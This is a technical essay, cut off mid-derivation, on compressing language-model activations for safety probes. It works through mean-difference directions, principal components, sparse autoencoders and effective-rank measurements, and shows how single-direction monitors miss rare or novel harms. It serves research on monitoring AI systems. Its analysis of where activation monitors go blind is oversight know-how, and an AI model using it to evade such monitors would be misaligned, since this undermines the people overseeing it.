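# How much safety-relevant information survives when activations are compressed to a few dimensions

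## Activations, probes and what it means to compress them

A large language model is a program that continues text. It splits its input into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a long list of numbers, which a stack of layers then revises. The last list determines the probabilities of the next token. The list for one token at one layer is called an *activation*. AI safety researchers train small classifiers that need little compute on activations to estimate whether a request is harmful or whether the model's own reply is deceptive. Nearly all of these classifiers reduce the activation to a few numbers, often just one. How much safety-relevant information survives this reduction matters in practice because some of the harms that worry people most have few or no recorded examples.

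### Where the numbers come from

Most language models are transformers, in which every layer adds something to a running total. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, write the bookkeeping like this:

$$\tilde{x}_i^{(l)} = x_i^{(l)} + \mathrm{Attn}^{(l)}\big(x_{1:i}^{(l)}\big), \qquad x_i^{(l+1)} = \tilde{x}_i^{(l)} + \mathrm{MLP}^{(l)}\big(\tilde{x}_i^{(l)}\big)$$

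Here $x_i^{(l)}$ is the vector for token $i$ at the start of layer $l$. Attention brings in information from earlier tokens, the MLP (a small feed-forward network) works on one token at a time, and each adds its output to a running total called the *residual stream*. Most safety probes take their activations from the residual stream, but *The Geometry of Harmfulness in LLMs through Subconcept Probing* (2025) uses the attention output before it is added.

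The length of the vector is the model's *hidden size*. *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* (Llorente-Saguer, 2026) lists a hidden size of 896 for Qwen2.5-0.5B, a model with half a billion parameters, and 2,048 for Llama-3.2-1B. *A Comparative Study of Learning Paradigms in Large Language Models* (2024) lists 4,096 for Llama-3-8B, a typical model with eight billion parameters. Qwen2.5-0.5B has 24 layers, so a 50-token prompt produces 1,200 of these vectors, which contain a little over a million numbers in total. A designer who uses only one layer and one token discards more than 99.9% of those numbers before any deliberate compression.

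Nobody knows in advance which layer is best. Llorente-Saguer fits a detector at every layer and keeps the one that does best on a small validation set, which was layer 22 of 24 in the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-0.5B and layer 5 of 16 in the instruction-tuned Llama-3.2-1B. Others use a rule of thumb. *Prompted to Discriminate* (2026) uses a layer about two thirds of the way up, and *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) uses one from the middle. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes another option, which is to join the activations of several layers end to end into one longer vector.

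Researchers must also choose which tokens' activations to use. Many use the last token of the prompt because attention lets it draw on everything before it, which is the reason Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) give in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*. The alternative is *pooling*, which merges the vectors of all tokens into one. Mean-pooling averages them, so fifty harmful tokens in a document of ten thousand hardly change the result. Kramár and colleagues built a probe that keeps only the highest-scoring tokens to avoid this dilution. Max-pooling takes the largest value of each coordinate across all tokens, so the result can mix numbers from different tokens and match no vector that the model produced.

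### Four numbers down to one

Imagine a model with a hidden size of four. Over a set of benign requests its activations average (1, 2, 0, 4), and over a set of harmful ones they average (3, 2, 1, 2). Subtracting the benign average from the harmful one gives (2, 0, 1, −2), a vector of length 3, and dividing by that length gives the unit vector

$$w = \left(\tfrac{2}{3},\ 0,\ \tfrac{1}{3},\ -\tfrac{2}{3}\right).$$

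A unit vector like this is a *direction*, and this one is the *mean-difference direction*. In general, with $\mu_H$ and $\mu_B$ for the harmful and benign averages,

$$w = \frac{\mu_H - \mu_B}{\lVert \mu_H - \mu_B \rVert}.$$

To *project* an activation onto the direction, we multiply their matching coordinates and add the products. A new request with the activation (4, 5, 1, 1) gets the score (8 + 0 + 1 − 2)/3, about 2.33. The benign average scores −2 and the harmful average scores 1, so a monitor with its threshold halfway between them, at −0.5, flags the request.

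But (4, −20, 1, 1) and (4, 5, 3, 2) also score 2.33. Once the four numbers are reduced to one, no later step can tell these activations apart. Loss here means only that. If the difference between them is unrelated to harm, the loss doesn't matter. Projecting onto two or more directions keeps one coordinate per direction, and all the points that can be reached by combining those directions form a *subspace*.

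A *probe* is a small classifier that takes activations as its input. Most probes are linear. They compute a score $w \cdot x + b$, where the weights $w$ and the offset $b$ are learned from labelled examples, and flag the input when the score passes a threshold. (With mean-pooling, averaging the activations first gives the same score as averaging the per-token scores afterwards.) Using the mean-difference direction as $w$ takes the least computation because it needs only two averages and no training, but it ignores how widely the activations scatter around those averages. Logistic regression, the common trained alternative, takes that scatter into account. Both methods compress 4,096 coordinates to one dimension, and access to all 4,096 when finding $w$ only widens the choice of that dimension.

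### By variance, by labels, or by a learned code

*Variance-ranked compression* uses no labels. It finds the direction along which the activations vary most, then the direction at right angles to it with the most remaining variation, and so on. These directions are the *principal components*, and the compression keeps the top few. Suppose that the second coordinate of the toy model ranges from −20 to 20 in ordinary use, perhaps because it tracks the language of the prompt, while the other three vary by a unit or two. The top principal component then lies almost exactly along the second coordinate. It accounts for nearly all the variance, but the harmful and benign averages are the same on it. In one of their baselines, Kantamneni and colleagues keep the top principal components and then fit a logistic regression to them, so they use the labels only after discarding the other components.

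*Label-guided compression* keeps the directions that best separate labelled classes. These can be the mean-difference direction or a small set of probe directions, one for each category of harm. This approach ignores large but irrelevant variation, such as the second coordinate above. However, a kind of harm without a label has no influence on which directions it keeps.

The remaining option is a code that a second network learns from unlabelled activations, and the standard example is the *sparse autoencoder*. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) gives the general form:

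$$h = \sigma\big(W_{\mathrm{enc}}(x - b_{\mathrm{dec}}) + b_{\mathrm{enc}}\big), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\mathrm{dec}}\,h + b_{\mathrm{dec}}$$

The code $h$ has many more entries than the activation $x$, and training pushes $\hat{x}$ towards $x$ while keeping most entries of $h$ at zero. Some versions do this by penalising active entries, while a TopK autoencoder sets all but the $k$ largest entries to zero. Each entry is a *feature*, which researchers hope will match a recognisable concept, though *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) notes that matching active entries to the model's own features takes further evaluation. In *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026) used an autoencoder for Gemma-2-9b with 16,384 features, of which about 408 are active at a time. Few researchers need to train their own, since McDougall, Conmy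 and colleagues (2025) released a set for every layer of the Gemma 3 models, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters, in *Gemma Scope 2*.

Probing even a code of 16,384 entries involves two reductions. The code omits the reconstruction error, $x - \hat{x}$, and the probe seldom uses all the entries. Kantamneni and colleagues keep the 16 or 128 features whose average activity differs most between the two classes, while Tyagi and Heimersheim keep 1,024. That selection uses labels, so in practice these probes combine a learned code with label-guided compression.

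### Four things called "dimensionality"

Statements such as "harmfulness is one-dimensional" and "activations have about twenty dimensions" often aren't comparable, because "dimension" can refer to at least four different measurements.

The *rank of a set of directions* is the number of them that are independent. Researchers can fit one probe per harm category, as in *The Geometry of Harmfulness in LLMs through Subconcept Probing*, and stack the resulting vectors to see whether they lie mostly in a few dimensions. Measured vectors almost never line up perfectly, so researchers usually report an *effective rank*, which is the number of directions needed to account for, say, 95% of the squared size of the whole set. This number can be computed even if none of the probes works as a detector.

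*Intrinsic dimension* describes the cloud of activations itself, with no reference to harm: in how many independent ways can a point move and stay inside the cloud? A common estimator, TwoNN, needs only the distances from each point to its nearest and second-nearest neighbours. Call their ratio $\mu$. If points lie evenly on a patch of dimension $d$, the probability that the ratio is below $\mu$ is

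$$F(\mu) = 1 - \mu^{-d}.$$

On a line, a point's second-nearest neighbour is more than 10% farther away than its nearest in 91% of cases. In twenty dimensions this happens in only 15%, so $d$ can be estimated from the observed distance ratios. In six models with hidden sizes from 768 to 2,048, *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models* (2026) reports estimates that peak at about 19 to 22, and *Shaping Latent Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) describes a rise through the early layers and a gradual fall towards the output. Capturing the activations may still take more than twenty principal components, because a curved sheet of dimension twenty can bend through hundreds of dimensions. A circle, for example, has an intrinsic dimension of one but takes two coordinates to draw.

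The *smallest number of coordinates that keeps detection* is the measure closest to what a monitor's designer wants to know. It is defined only for a given compression method, detector type and acceptable drop in performance.

Finally, researchers count the *directions they must remove before detection fails*. They fit a probe, project its direction out of every activation ($x' = x - (w \cdot x)\,w$), fit a new probe on the remainder, and repeat until the new probe does no better than chance. In *Iterative Erasure Count Is Not an Affine-Invariant Concept Dimension*, Jin, Dong and colleagues (2026) proved with a small example that a high count does not imply that a concept spreads over many dimensions. Let $S$ and $N$ be independent random numbers, and let the label be the sign of $S$. If the activation is $(S, N)$, the probe uses the first coordinate, and removing it leaves only noise, so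 the count is one. Now let the activation be $(S + N, N)$. It carries the same information, since subtracting the second coordinate from the first recovers $S$. The best probe does this subtraction, along the direction (1, −1). Projecting this direction out leaves $S + 2N$ (up to scale), whose sign still agrees with the label about 65% of the time. A second removal is therefore necessary, and the count is two.

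The measurements disagree on the second version of the activation. Its cloud has an intrinsic dimension of two and the removal procedure also returns two, but one coordinate is enough for perfect detection. The removal count also depends on which direction is removed first. Here the mean-difference direction is (1, 0), and projecting it out leaves pure noise after one step. This agrees with a theorem in *LEACE* (Belrose et al., 2023) that linear classifiers can do no better than a constant guess if and only if the classes have equal averages, so one well-chosen removal is enough for a yes/no label. The theorem covers only linear classifiers. *MANCE* (2026) points out that after such a removal, a nonlinear probe can still use differences in how the two classes spread around their common average.

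Rank can also overstate how many dimensions are needed to detect harm. Suppose that ten categories of harm each shift the activation along a separate axis, with all the axes at right angles. The shifts have rank ten, but a single direction, their normalised sum, picks up every category at about a third of its full strength. Whether a third is enough depends on the noise, which rank doesn't measure.

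### Scores, thresholds and unfamiliar data

Two measures of detection are common in this literature. *AUROC* is the chance that a randomly chosen harmful case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen benign one. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. *Recall at 1% false positives* is the share of harmful cases flagged when the threshold is set to flag 1% of benign ones.

AUROC and recall at a low false-positive rate can differ widely. A detector could give 95% of benign requests a score of 0, every harmful request a score between 1 and 9, and the last 5% of benign requests (from security researchers or novelists, for example) scores above 10. Its AUROC would be 0.95. But flagging only 1% of benign requests would require a threshold above 10, which is higher than any harmful request scores, so its recall would be zero. Real detectors show a milder version of this gap.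 Llorente-Saguer found that a safety classifier with nine billion parameters had an AUROC of 0.94 but a recall of 0.30. Neither measure depends on how common harm is, but the share of alarms that are false in deployment does. If 100 of a million requests are harmful, a 1% false-positive rate produces about 10,000 false alarms and at most 100 true ones.

Recall at 1% false positives also often doesn't show how well a fixed threshold works on new data, because researchers often set a new threshold for each test set. A deployed monitor has to use a threshold chosen in advance. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) warns that a threshold from one dataset does not carry over to another. The general problem is called *distribution shift*, a difference between the data used to build a detector and the data it is later applied to. Examples include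 longer conversations, another language and deliberate attempts to disguise a request.

A *rare harm* makes up a very small share of the fitting data or live traffic. A *novel harm* is a kind that is absent from the data used to build both the monitor and its compression. *A Unifying Review of Deep and Shallow Anomaly Detection* (Ruff, Kauffmann and colleagues, 2020) draws a similar distinction using cats. An unusual breed such as the LaPerm is an outlier, a low-probability member of a known population, while a newly created breed is a novelty, which extends the population. Ten labelled examples of a rare harm can still influence the choice of directions, as in the work of Tyagi and Heimersheim, who train probes on one to ten positive examples and hundreds or thousands of negative ones. A novel harm has no examples to influence that choice, so detecting it depends on whether it shows up in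 coordinates kept for another reason.

Five sets of prompts come up again and again in the experiments. The counts are those in Llorente-Saguer's study:

- AdvBench: 520 direct harmful instructions.
- HarmBench: 200 standard harmful behaviours.
- JailbreakBench: 100 harmful goals.
- Alpaca: ordinary, general-purpose instructions, which serve as the benign class.
- XSTest: 250 benign prompts that superficially resemble harmful ones.

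Results on these sets can be misleading. Every AdvBench prompt in that study ended in a punctuation mark and almost no Alpaca prompt did, so a rule that checks only the final character reaches an AUROC above 0.99. Llorente-Saguer strips the punctuation first. Holding out a whole set also doesn't guarantee that the harms in it are new to the probe. A probe trained on AdvBench and tested on HarmBench is tested on new wording from a new source, but both sets may contain the same kinds of harm, such as requests for malware.

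### Information for whom?

In classical information theory, compression can never add information about a label, and the amount it destroys is a fixed quantity, the drop in mutual information. That quantity takes no account of whether anyone can use what remains. An encrypted message has high mutual information with the plans it describes and is useless to an opponent without the key, an example in Xu and colleagues (2020), *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*. Their alternative measures information relative to a family $\mathcal{V}$ of permitted predictors, such as all linear probes:

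$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(Z \to Y) = H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid Z)$$

The last term is the lowest average prediction error (in log loss) that any member of the family achieves on the label $Y$ when given the representation $Z$, and the term before it is the lowest error without $Z$. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) notes that a label encoded nonlinearly in an activation can have high mutual information with it but almost no information that a linear probe can use. The errors are also averaged over a particular population of inputs, so a harm that makes up one case in a million barely affects them. A claim that a few dimensions keep "the safety information" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the label, the population and the detector.

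## What a few dimensions can and cannot keep, in theory

A simple model of activations lets us calculate the losses exactly. Suppose benign activations have $d$ coordinates that vary independently, each following a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Data rescaled to this form are called *whitened*. Suppose also that each kind of harm shifts the whole distribution by a fixed vector $m$ without changing its shape. The length of $m$, in standard deviations, measures how strongly that harm shows up in the activations.

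Projecting onto a unit vector $w$ gives benign inputs scores with mean 0 and harmful inputs scores with mean $w \cdot m$, both with standard deviation 1. A threshold of 2.33 flags 1% of benign inputs, so the recall is

$$R = \Phi(w \cdot m - 2.33),$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal number falls below $z$. A shift of 5 along $w$ gives $\Phi(2.67)$, or 99.6%. Every recall figure calculated from the model assumes this 1% false-positive rate.

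### One number is enough for a question known in advance

The density of the harmful cloud at $x$ is proportional to $\exp(-\lVert x - m\rVert^2/2)$, and that of the benign cloud to $\exp(-\lVert x\rVert^2/2)$. In the logarithm of their ratio, the $\lVert x\rVert^2$ terms cancel:

$$\log\frac{p_H(x)}{p_B(x)} = m \cdot x - \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert m\rVert^2.$$

The activation enters only through $m \cdot x$, its projection onto the mean-difference direction (up to scale), so the other $d - 1$ dimensions contain nothing further about the label. If the two clouds share a covariance matrix $\Sigma$ that isn't the identity, the same cancellation leaves the direction $\Sigma^{-1}(\mu_H - \mu_B)$. *Divergence Maximizing Linear Projection for Supervised Dimension Reduction* (2024) proves that this projection is the best possible. *Fisher Lecture* (Cook, 2007) credits Rao with showing in 1962 that this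 projection, Fisher's linear discriminant, is *sufficient*, meaning it keeps everything the data contain about the label.

Most of this has little to do with Gaussians. For any yes/no label and any distribution, the log-odds of harm given the activation,

$$s(x) = \log\frac{P(\text{harmful} \mid x)}{P(\text{benign} \mid x)},$$

is a single number, and no detector can do better than one that applies a threshold to it. So a lossless compression to one dimension always exists for a known label. "One dimension suffices" is therefore weak news: it would be true however many separate directions harm occupied. The Gaussian assumption with equal covariance adds only that the number is a linear function of the activation, which a linear probe can compute.

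When the covariances differ, the best score is no longer linear. Cook gives an example in which the classes have the same mean and differ only in how widely they spread along one direction. The square of the projection onto that direction is then sufficient. A linear score along it has an AUROC of 0.5, because harmful cases lie equally often on either side of the benign average. *Training-Free versus Training-Based Intent Classification in LLMs* (2026) makes a similar point about classifying what a user wants. It models each intent with its own variance per coordinate, so the smallest sufficient summary includes squared terms as well as linear ones.

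With $C$ classes, lossless compression must preserve $C - 1$ log-ratios, one for each class other than the benign one. In the whitened model, each log-ratio is a projection onto that class's shift, so preserving them all takes up to $C - 1$ directions. Fewer can be enough. For example, if three kinds of harm shift activations in the same direction by different amounts, they need only that one direction. The 55 harm subcategories in *The Geometry of Harmfulness in LLMs through Subconcept Probing*, plus a benign class, could need as many as 55 directions.

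Safety monitors usually pool these categories under one label, "harmful". If type $k$ makes up a share $\pi_k$ of the harmful cases and shifts activations by $m_k$, the best score is, up to a constant,

$$s(x) = \log \sum_k \pi_k \exp\!\big(m_k \cdot x - \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert m_k\rVert^2\big).$$

This is still one number, but computing it requires every projection $m_k \cdot x$. A linear probe replaces the sum of exponentials with one weighted sum of coordinates, which can lose the information about a rare harm.

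### A rare harm barely moves the average

Suppose that two types of harm shift activations by 5 standard deviations at right angles to each other, and that the first type makes up 99% of the harmful training data. The average harmful activation is then

$$0.99 \times (5, 0) + 0.01 \times (0, 5) = (4.95,\ 0.05).$$

Dividing by the length gives a direction of about (0.99995, 0.0101). Along this direction, the common type keeps almost all of its shift of 5, and the detector catches 99.6% of those cases. The rare type's shift shrinks from 5 to 0.05, and the detector catches 1.1% of those cases, barely more than the 1% of benign inputs it flags by mistake. Recall over all harmful cases still looks excellent, at 98.6%.

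The loss is severe well before a type becomes as rare as 1%:

| Rare type's share of harmful data | Recall on rare type | Recall on common type | Pooled recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.1% | 99.6% | 98.6% |
| 10% | 3.8% | 99.6% | 90.0% |
| 33% | 46% | 98% | 81% |
| 50% | 89% | 89% | 89% |

The detector catches less than half of the rare type until that type makes up about a third of the harmful examples. Pooled recall is highest in the first row, where the detector misses nearly all examples of one of the two harms.

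Neither type is hard to detect. A detector that keeps both directions and flags an input when either score passes 2.57 catches 99.2% of each type, with a total false-positive rate of 1%. Keeping both raises pooled recall from 98.6% to 99.2%, a difference that a developer comparing two designs on an ordinary test set could dismiss as noise.

A better choice of single direction can partly fix this. Logistic regression penalises a case more the further it falls on the wrong side, so its direction can lean further towards the rare type than the mean difference does. A developer can also weight the types equally, but only if somebody has labelled them. Even so, no single direction in this example catches more than 89% of both types at once.

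### A rare harm adds almost no variance

Variance-ranked compression ignores labels, so it doesn't favour the common harm for being common among labelled cases. It has its own problem with rarity. Let a group with frequency $p$ be shifted by $m$ along some direction. An input's position there is ordinary noise plus $m$ times a variable that is 1 with probability $p$ and 0 otherwise. That variable has variance $p(1-p)$, so the group adds

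$$p(1-p)\,m^2$$

to the variance along the direction. With $p = 0.001$ and $m = 10$ the addition is 0.1, against a background of 1. Yet a shift of 10 standard deviations is enormous, and a detector that looked along this direction would miss practically none of the group.

In a research dataset with equal numbers of harmful and benign prompts, the same shift adds $0.5 \times 0.5 \times 100 = 25$ to the variance. Harm would dominate the first principal component of that dataset but would be absent from the leading components in live traffic. When a plot shows harmful and benign prompts separating along the top two components, the separation is therefore partly a result of how the researchers mixed the data.

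In perfectly whitened data even an addition of 0.1 would put the harm first, since 1.1 is more than 1. But nobody knows the true variances, and in many dimensions the estimates are noisy. Bandeira, Singer and Strohmer (2026), in *Mathematics of Data Science*, derive the point at which an extra variance $\beta$ in one direction becomes visible in $n$ samples:

$$\beta > \sqrt{d/n}.$$

For $\beta = 0.1$ and $d = 4{,}096$, the threshold is about 410,000 samples. *Sparse PCA* (2024) reports that below the threshold the top component is almost orthogonal to the true direction, and that if the true direction is unrestricted, no other method reliably detects the extra variance either. That impossibility result assumes Gaussian variation, so a method that looks for directions in which the data are skewed might still find a small distant cluster, which isn't Gaussian. Above the threshold, accuracy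 improves gradually. By a formula in *High-Dimensional Data Analysis for Elliptically Symmetric Distributions* (2026), 820,000 samples would give a top component whose squared overlap with the true direction is about 48%.

Labels make the rare group's direction much easier to find. About 410 of the 410,000 inputs belong to the group. Someone who knew which ones could average them to get a direction along which the group keeps a shift of about 9.5 out of 10. Without labels, the same data are barely enough for the direction to start becoming detectable.

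More traffic solves the sampling problem. *Fluctuations of sample eigenvalues in a spiked covariance model with Haar-rotated spikes* (2026) confirms that the threshold disappears as the ratio of samples to dimensions grows without bound. But the harm can still rank too low to be kept. If fifty benign sources of variation, such as language, topic and length, each have a variance above 1.1, the harm ranks fifty-first however much data there is, and a monitor that keeps twenty components discards it.

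Statisticians have argued for decades about whether low-variance components can be safely dropped before a regression, a dispute that Cook reviews. David Cox objected in 1968 that an outcome might just as well depend on the least important component as on the first. Mosteller and Tukey granted in 1977 that a malicious person could always invent such an outcome, but trusted that nature is "tricky, but not downright mean". In one of Cook's examples, the protein content of ground wheat is predicted from light reflected at six wavelengths. The quantities that best predicted protein were most strongly related to the second, third and sixth components, and ranking by variance would discard the sixth first. Mosteller and Tukey's optimism also fits safety badly because some of the people who send harmful requests are malicious and choose their wording to look ordinary.

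Rescaling the data before compression can help or hurt. Dividing by the benign spread leaves variance above 1 along the harmful shift. Whitening with the covariance of the whole mixture, harmful cases included, makes the variance exactly 1 in every direction, so the principal components become arbitrary. Cook argues similarly that standardisation in regression should use the variation that remains within a class, and that components of data standardised by their total variation may have little to do with the outcome.

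### What more directions buy, and what they cost

Suppose ten equally common types of harm shift activations in directions at right angles to each other. The mean-difference direction weights the types equally and, as noted earlier, keeps about a third of each type's shift. A shift of 5 is reduced to about 1.58, so the detector catches only 23% of each type. If each type has its own direction and an input is flagged when any score is high, there are ten chances of a false alarm, so the threshold has to rise from 2.33 to 3.09. The detector still catches 97% of each type.

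| Harm types, all at right angles | One equal-weight direction | One direction per type |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 89% | 99% |
| 10 | 23% | 97% |
| 55 | 5% | 93% |

Going from 1 direction to 55 gives more chances for a false alarm, but correcting for this raises the threshold only from 2.33 to 3.56 standard deviations, because the tail of a bell curve falls so fast. On these figures, a designer with good directions for many harms should use all of them.

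Getting good directions is the expensive part. Suppose the developer estimates a type's shift by averaging $n$ examples and subtracting a well-measured benign average. Each coordinate of the estimate has an error with variance $1/n$, and over $d$ coordinates the squared errors add up to about $d/n$. Projected onto the estimated direction, the true shift becomes roughly

$$\frac{\lVert m\rVert^2}{\sqrt{\lVert m\rVert^2 + d/n}}.$$

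With ten examples in 4,096 dimensions, $d/n$ is about 410, much larger than the squared shift of 25. A shift of 5 therefore shrinks to 1.2, and recall falls to 13%. Recall rises to 77% with a hundred examples and 99% with a thousand. *The Geometry of Harmfulness in LLMs through Subconcept Probing* used ten prompts per subcategory for its 55 probes.

Fan and Fan (2008), in *High-dimensional classification using features annealed independence rules*, proved a general version of this. When the squared shift is small compared with $\sqrt{d/n}$, a classifier that uses every coordinate can do no better than guessing, even if knowing the true averages would let someone separate the classes perfectly. Every coordinate adds estimation error, even if the classes don't differ on it. Their remedy is to keep only the coordinates where the two averages differ most relative to the noise. *A Selective Overview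 of Variable Selection in High Dimensional Feature Space* (2009) explains that this works because the signal stops growing once the useful coordinates are included, while the penalty for using all $d$ grows like $\sqrt{d}$.

Compression can therefore make a rare harm easier to detect as well as harder. If the developer already knew ten dimensions that contained the shift, ten examples would be plenty. The error term $d/n$ would fall from 410 to 1, and recall would rise from 13% to 99.5%. But it is difficult to identify those dimensions before the rare examples arrive. Examples of other harms help only if their shifts overlap with the new one. With ten orthogonal types of harm, a thousand examples of the first provide no information about the axis of the second.

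### A harm that nobody anticipated

For a novel harm, the dimensions must be chosen before anyone knows what to look for. *Statistical reduction before the target is known* (de Heide, 2026) shows that for every later decision to go as well as it would have with the full data, the compression must be sufficient for the whole family of possibilities under consideration. In the paper's setting, which has finitely many possible observations, this requirement can rule out compression altogether. If no two observations have proportional likelihoods across all the possibilities, the only way to lose nothing is to keep every observation distinct, which merely relabels the data.

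The whitened model behaves the same way. Compare how likely two activations $x$ and $x'$ are under a shift $m$. Up to a factor that doesn't involve $m$, the ratio is

$$\exp\big(m \cdot (x - x')\big).$$

If $m$ may point anywhere, this ratio is the same for every $m$ only when $x = x'$. Merging any two activations then loses information about some possible harm, so we have to keep all 4,096 dimensions. If every possible shift lies within some ten-dimensional subspace, the ratio depends only on the projections of $x$ and $x'$ onto it, so keeping just those ten coordinates loses no information about the harm. The number of dimensions worth keeping therefore depends on which harms are possible as well as on the ones already observed. De Heide points out that requiring exact preservation for every decision is extreme, and that a compression can be coarser if it may lose a little information or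 serves a limited range of decisions.

Compressing to a few dimensions loses almost all of the signal if those dimensions have nothing to do with the new harm. The squared coordinates of a unit vector in $d$ dimensions add up to 1. If the vector points in a random direction, each squared coordinate averages $1/d$, so $k$ dimensions keep $k/d$ of the squared length on average. Ten of 4,096 dimensions keep 0.24%, which shrinks a shift of 5 to about 0.25 and makes recall practically equal to the false-positive rate. Fan and Fan proved that a classifier that projects onto a single random direction approaches guessing as the number of dimensions grows, unless the squared shift grows as fast.

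This is consistent with the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma, which guarantees that random projections can approximately preserve distances, because the guarantee is too loose to cover small shifts. Bandeira and colleagues give a bound under which about 660 dimensions are enough to keep every squared distance among a million points within 50% of its true value, whatever the original dimension. But two benign activations in 4,096 whitened dimensions have a typical squared distance of 8,192, and a shift of 5 adds only 25 to it, or 0.3%. Tightening the guarantee from 50% to 0.3% would take millions of dimensions, far more than the activation has.

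### Missing a shift or drowning it

Keeping every dimension also has risks. Ruff and colleagues describe the usual approach to unfamiliar cases, which is to model the normal data and flag whatever deviates from it, and they warn that noisy or irrelevant features can dominate distances and mask anomalies. We can quantify this effect with the whitened model.

With no idea where a shift will point, the natural score is the squared distance from the benign average, $\lVert x\rVert^2$. For benign inputs it averages $d$ with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2d}$, and a shift of $m$ adds $\lVert m\rVert^2$ on average. The shift therefore stands out by about

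$$\frac{\lVert m\rVert^2}{\sqrt{2d}}$$

standard deviations of the score. For a shift of 5 this is 5.6 in ten dimensions and 0.28 in 4,096. Squared distance catches about 86% of such cases in ten dimensions that contain the whole shift, 26% in a hundred, 4% in a thousand and 2% in 4,096. In the full space a shift has to reach about 14.6 standard deviations before this detector catches half the cases.

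Arias-Castro, Candès and Plan (2010), in *Global testing under sparse alternatives*, recall the classical result that squared distance has the best worst-case performance against shifts of a given length and unknown direction. So no detector can guarantee more than that 2% on a single activation. A detector can do better on some directions by favoring them over others. If the shift falls on one coordinate axis, for example, it can check each coordinate separately and flag the largest. In Arias-Castro and colleagues' comparison, the size of shift needed for detection grows like $d^{1/4}$ with squared distance and like $\sqrt{2\log d}$ with the largest coordinate. In 4,096 dimensions, these are 8 and about 4.1, before constants. At 1% false positives, checking coordinates separately would catch about 62% of shifts of size 5 that fall on a single axis, but this method fails when a shift spreads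 evenly over many axes. Sparse autoencoders can be read as a search for axes on which it works.

The two kinds of loss can be compared directly. Suppose that $k$ kept dimensions contain a share $\rho$ of the novel harm's squared shift. In those dimensions the shift stands out by $\rho\lVert m\rVert^2/\sqrt{2k}$, and in the full space by $\lVert m\rVert^2/\sqrt{2d}$. For squared distance, compression therefore wins roughly when

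$$\rho > \sqrt{k/d}.$$

Ten dimensions of 4,096 have to contain about 5% of the squared shift to beat keeping everything. That is a low bar in one sense, since discarding 95% of a harm's squared shift still breaks even. But 5% is also twenty times what ten random dimensions would contain. Compression chosen without regard to harm loses to no compression at all, and compression that is even slightly well informed about future harms wins. (Breaking even here means catching about 2% of the cases, so useful detection needs a much larger share.)

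### Where real activations depart from the model

Raw activations are far from whitened. If they were whitened, the mean difference and the covariance-corrected direction $\Sigma^{-1}(\mu_H - \mu_B)$ would coincide. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) compares the two in a model that must choose between conflicting instructions and reports an average absolute cosine of 0.022, so they are nearly at right angles. Both can predict the model's choice, but at its best layer the corrected direction reaches a balanced accuracy of 0.97, compared with 0.81 for the mean difference.

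A two-dimensional example shows how this happens. Benign activations have a standard deviation of 10 on the first coordinate and 1 on the second, and harm shifts them by (5, 3). The mean difference points mostly along the noisy first coordinate, and a detector that uses it catches 5% of harmful cases. The corrected direction points almost entirely along the second coordinate, and a detector that uses it catches 76%. A single direction can therefore fail even on one common harm if it is the wrong direction.

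Developers can whiten the activations themselves, but with 4,096 dimensions they would have to estimate about 8.4 million distinct entries in the covariance matrix. Estimating it adds error even in small problems. In one of Cook's simulations with ten variables and 50 samples, methods that had to estimate the covariance missed the right direction by 0.51 degrees, while a method given the true covariance missed it by 0.0034 degrees. Half a degree is harmless in ten dimensions, but Fan and Fan cite earlier work in which Fisher's discriminant performs badly when there are many variables.

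The other assumptions could make the recall figures too high or too low. Real activations may not be normally distributed, and heavier benign tails would push the 1% threshold above 2.33 and lower every recall figure. Harmful activations may be more or less spread out than benign ones, which gives a nonlinear detector more information and can leave a linear one with less. The model also scores one activation at a time. If ten tokens had the same shift of 5 and independent noise, averaging them would raise the effective shift to 15.8, and a squared-distance detector using all 4,096 dimensions would catch about 65% of harmful cases instead of 2%. Tokens in the same text share much of their context, so the real gain is probably smaller.

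The assumption that matters most for novel harms is that different harms shift activations at right angles to each other. Suppose instead that each of the ten types has a component of 3 along one shared axis and 4 along an axis of its own, so the total shift is still 5. The equal-weight direction now catches 82% of each type, up from 23%. An eleventh type, built the same way but absent from the training data, keeps a shift of 2.8 along that direction, and the detector catches 67% of it, compared with 1% if there were no shared component. Finding out which case is closer to the truth requires measuring the directions in real models.

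## Measuring how many directions harmfulness, refusal and truth occupy

The most direct attempt to find out whether different harms share an axis is the subconcept study that supplied the 55 harm categories mentioned earlier. Shah, Angeline and colleagues (2025), in *Death by a Thousand Directions*, trained one linear probe per category at every layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The categories range from racial hate to employment scams and weapons. The researchers stacked the 55 weight vectors into a matrix and computed its singular values $\sigma_1 \ge \sigma_2 \ge \dots$, whose squares show how much of the vectors' total squared length lies along each of a series of perpendicular directions. For a chosen share $\tau$, the effective rank is then

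$$K(\tau) = \min\Big\{m : \frac{\sum_{k=1}^{m}\sigma_k^2}{\sum_{k=1}^{55}\sigma_k^2} \ge \tau\Big\}.$$

At a share of 95%, the effective rank was 1 in every layer except the second-to-last. Shah and colleagues then projected each probe's direction out of the activations and trained 55 new probes, which were nearly as accurate as the originals. For the new probes, no layer had an effective rank of 1 at 95%, but every layer did at 84%, so the new directions also mostly align with one another. The results for Qwen2-7B-Instruct were similar at lower shares.

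An effective rank of 1 doesn't justify concluding that a monitor that uses one number would catch harms nobody anticipated. Such a monitor would work well if, in the whitened model, every harm shared 95% of its squared shift with a common axis. An unanticipated harm with a shift of 5 would then keep 4.87 of it along that axis, and a detector using that axis would catch 99.5% of cases.

### What an effective rank of 1 allows

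Take 55 unit vectors, each with a component along a shared axis $s$ and a component along a private axis $u_k$, with all the axes at right angles:

$$w_k = \sqrt{0.95}\,s + \sqrt{0.05}\,u_k.$$

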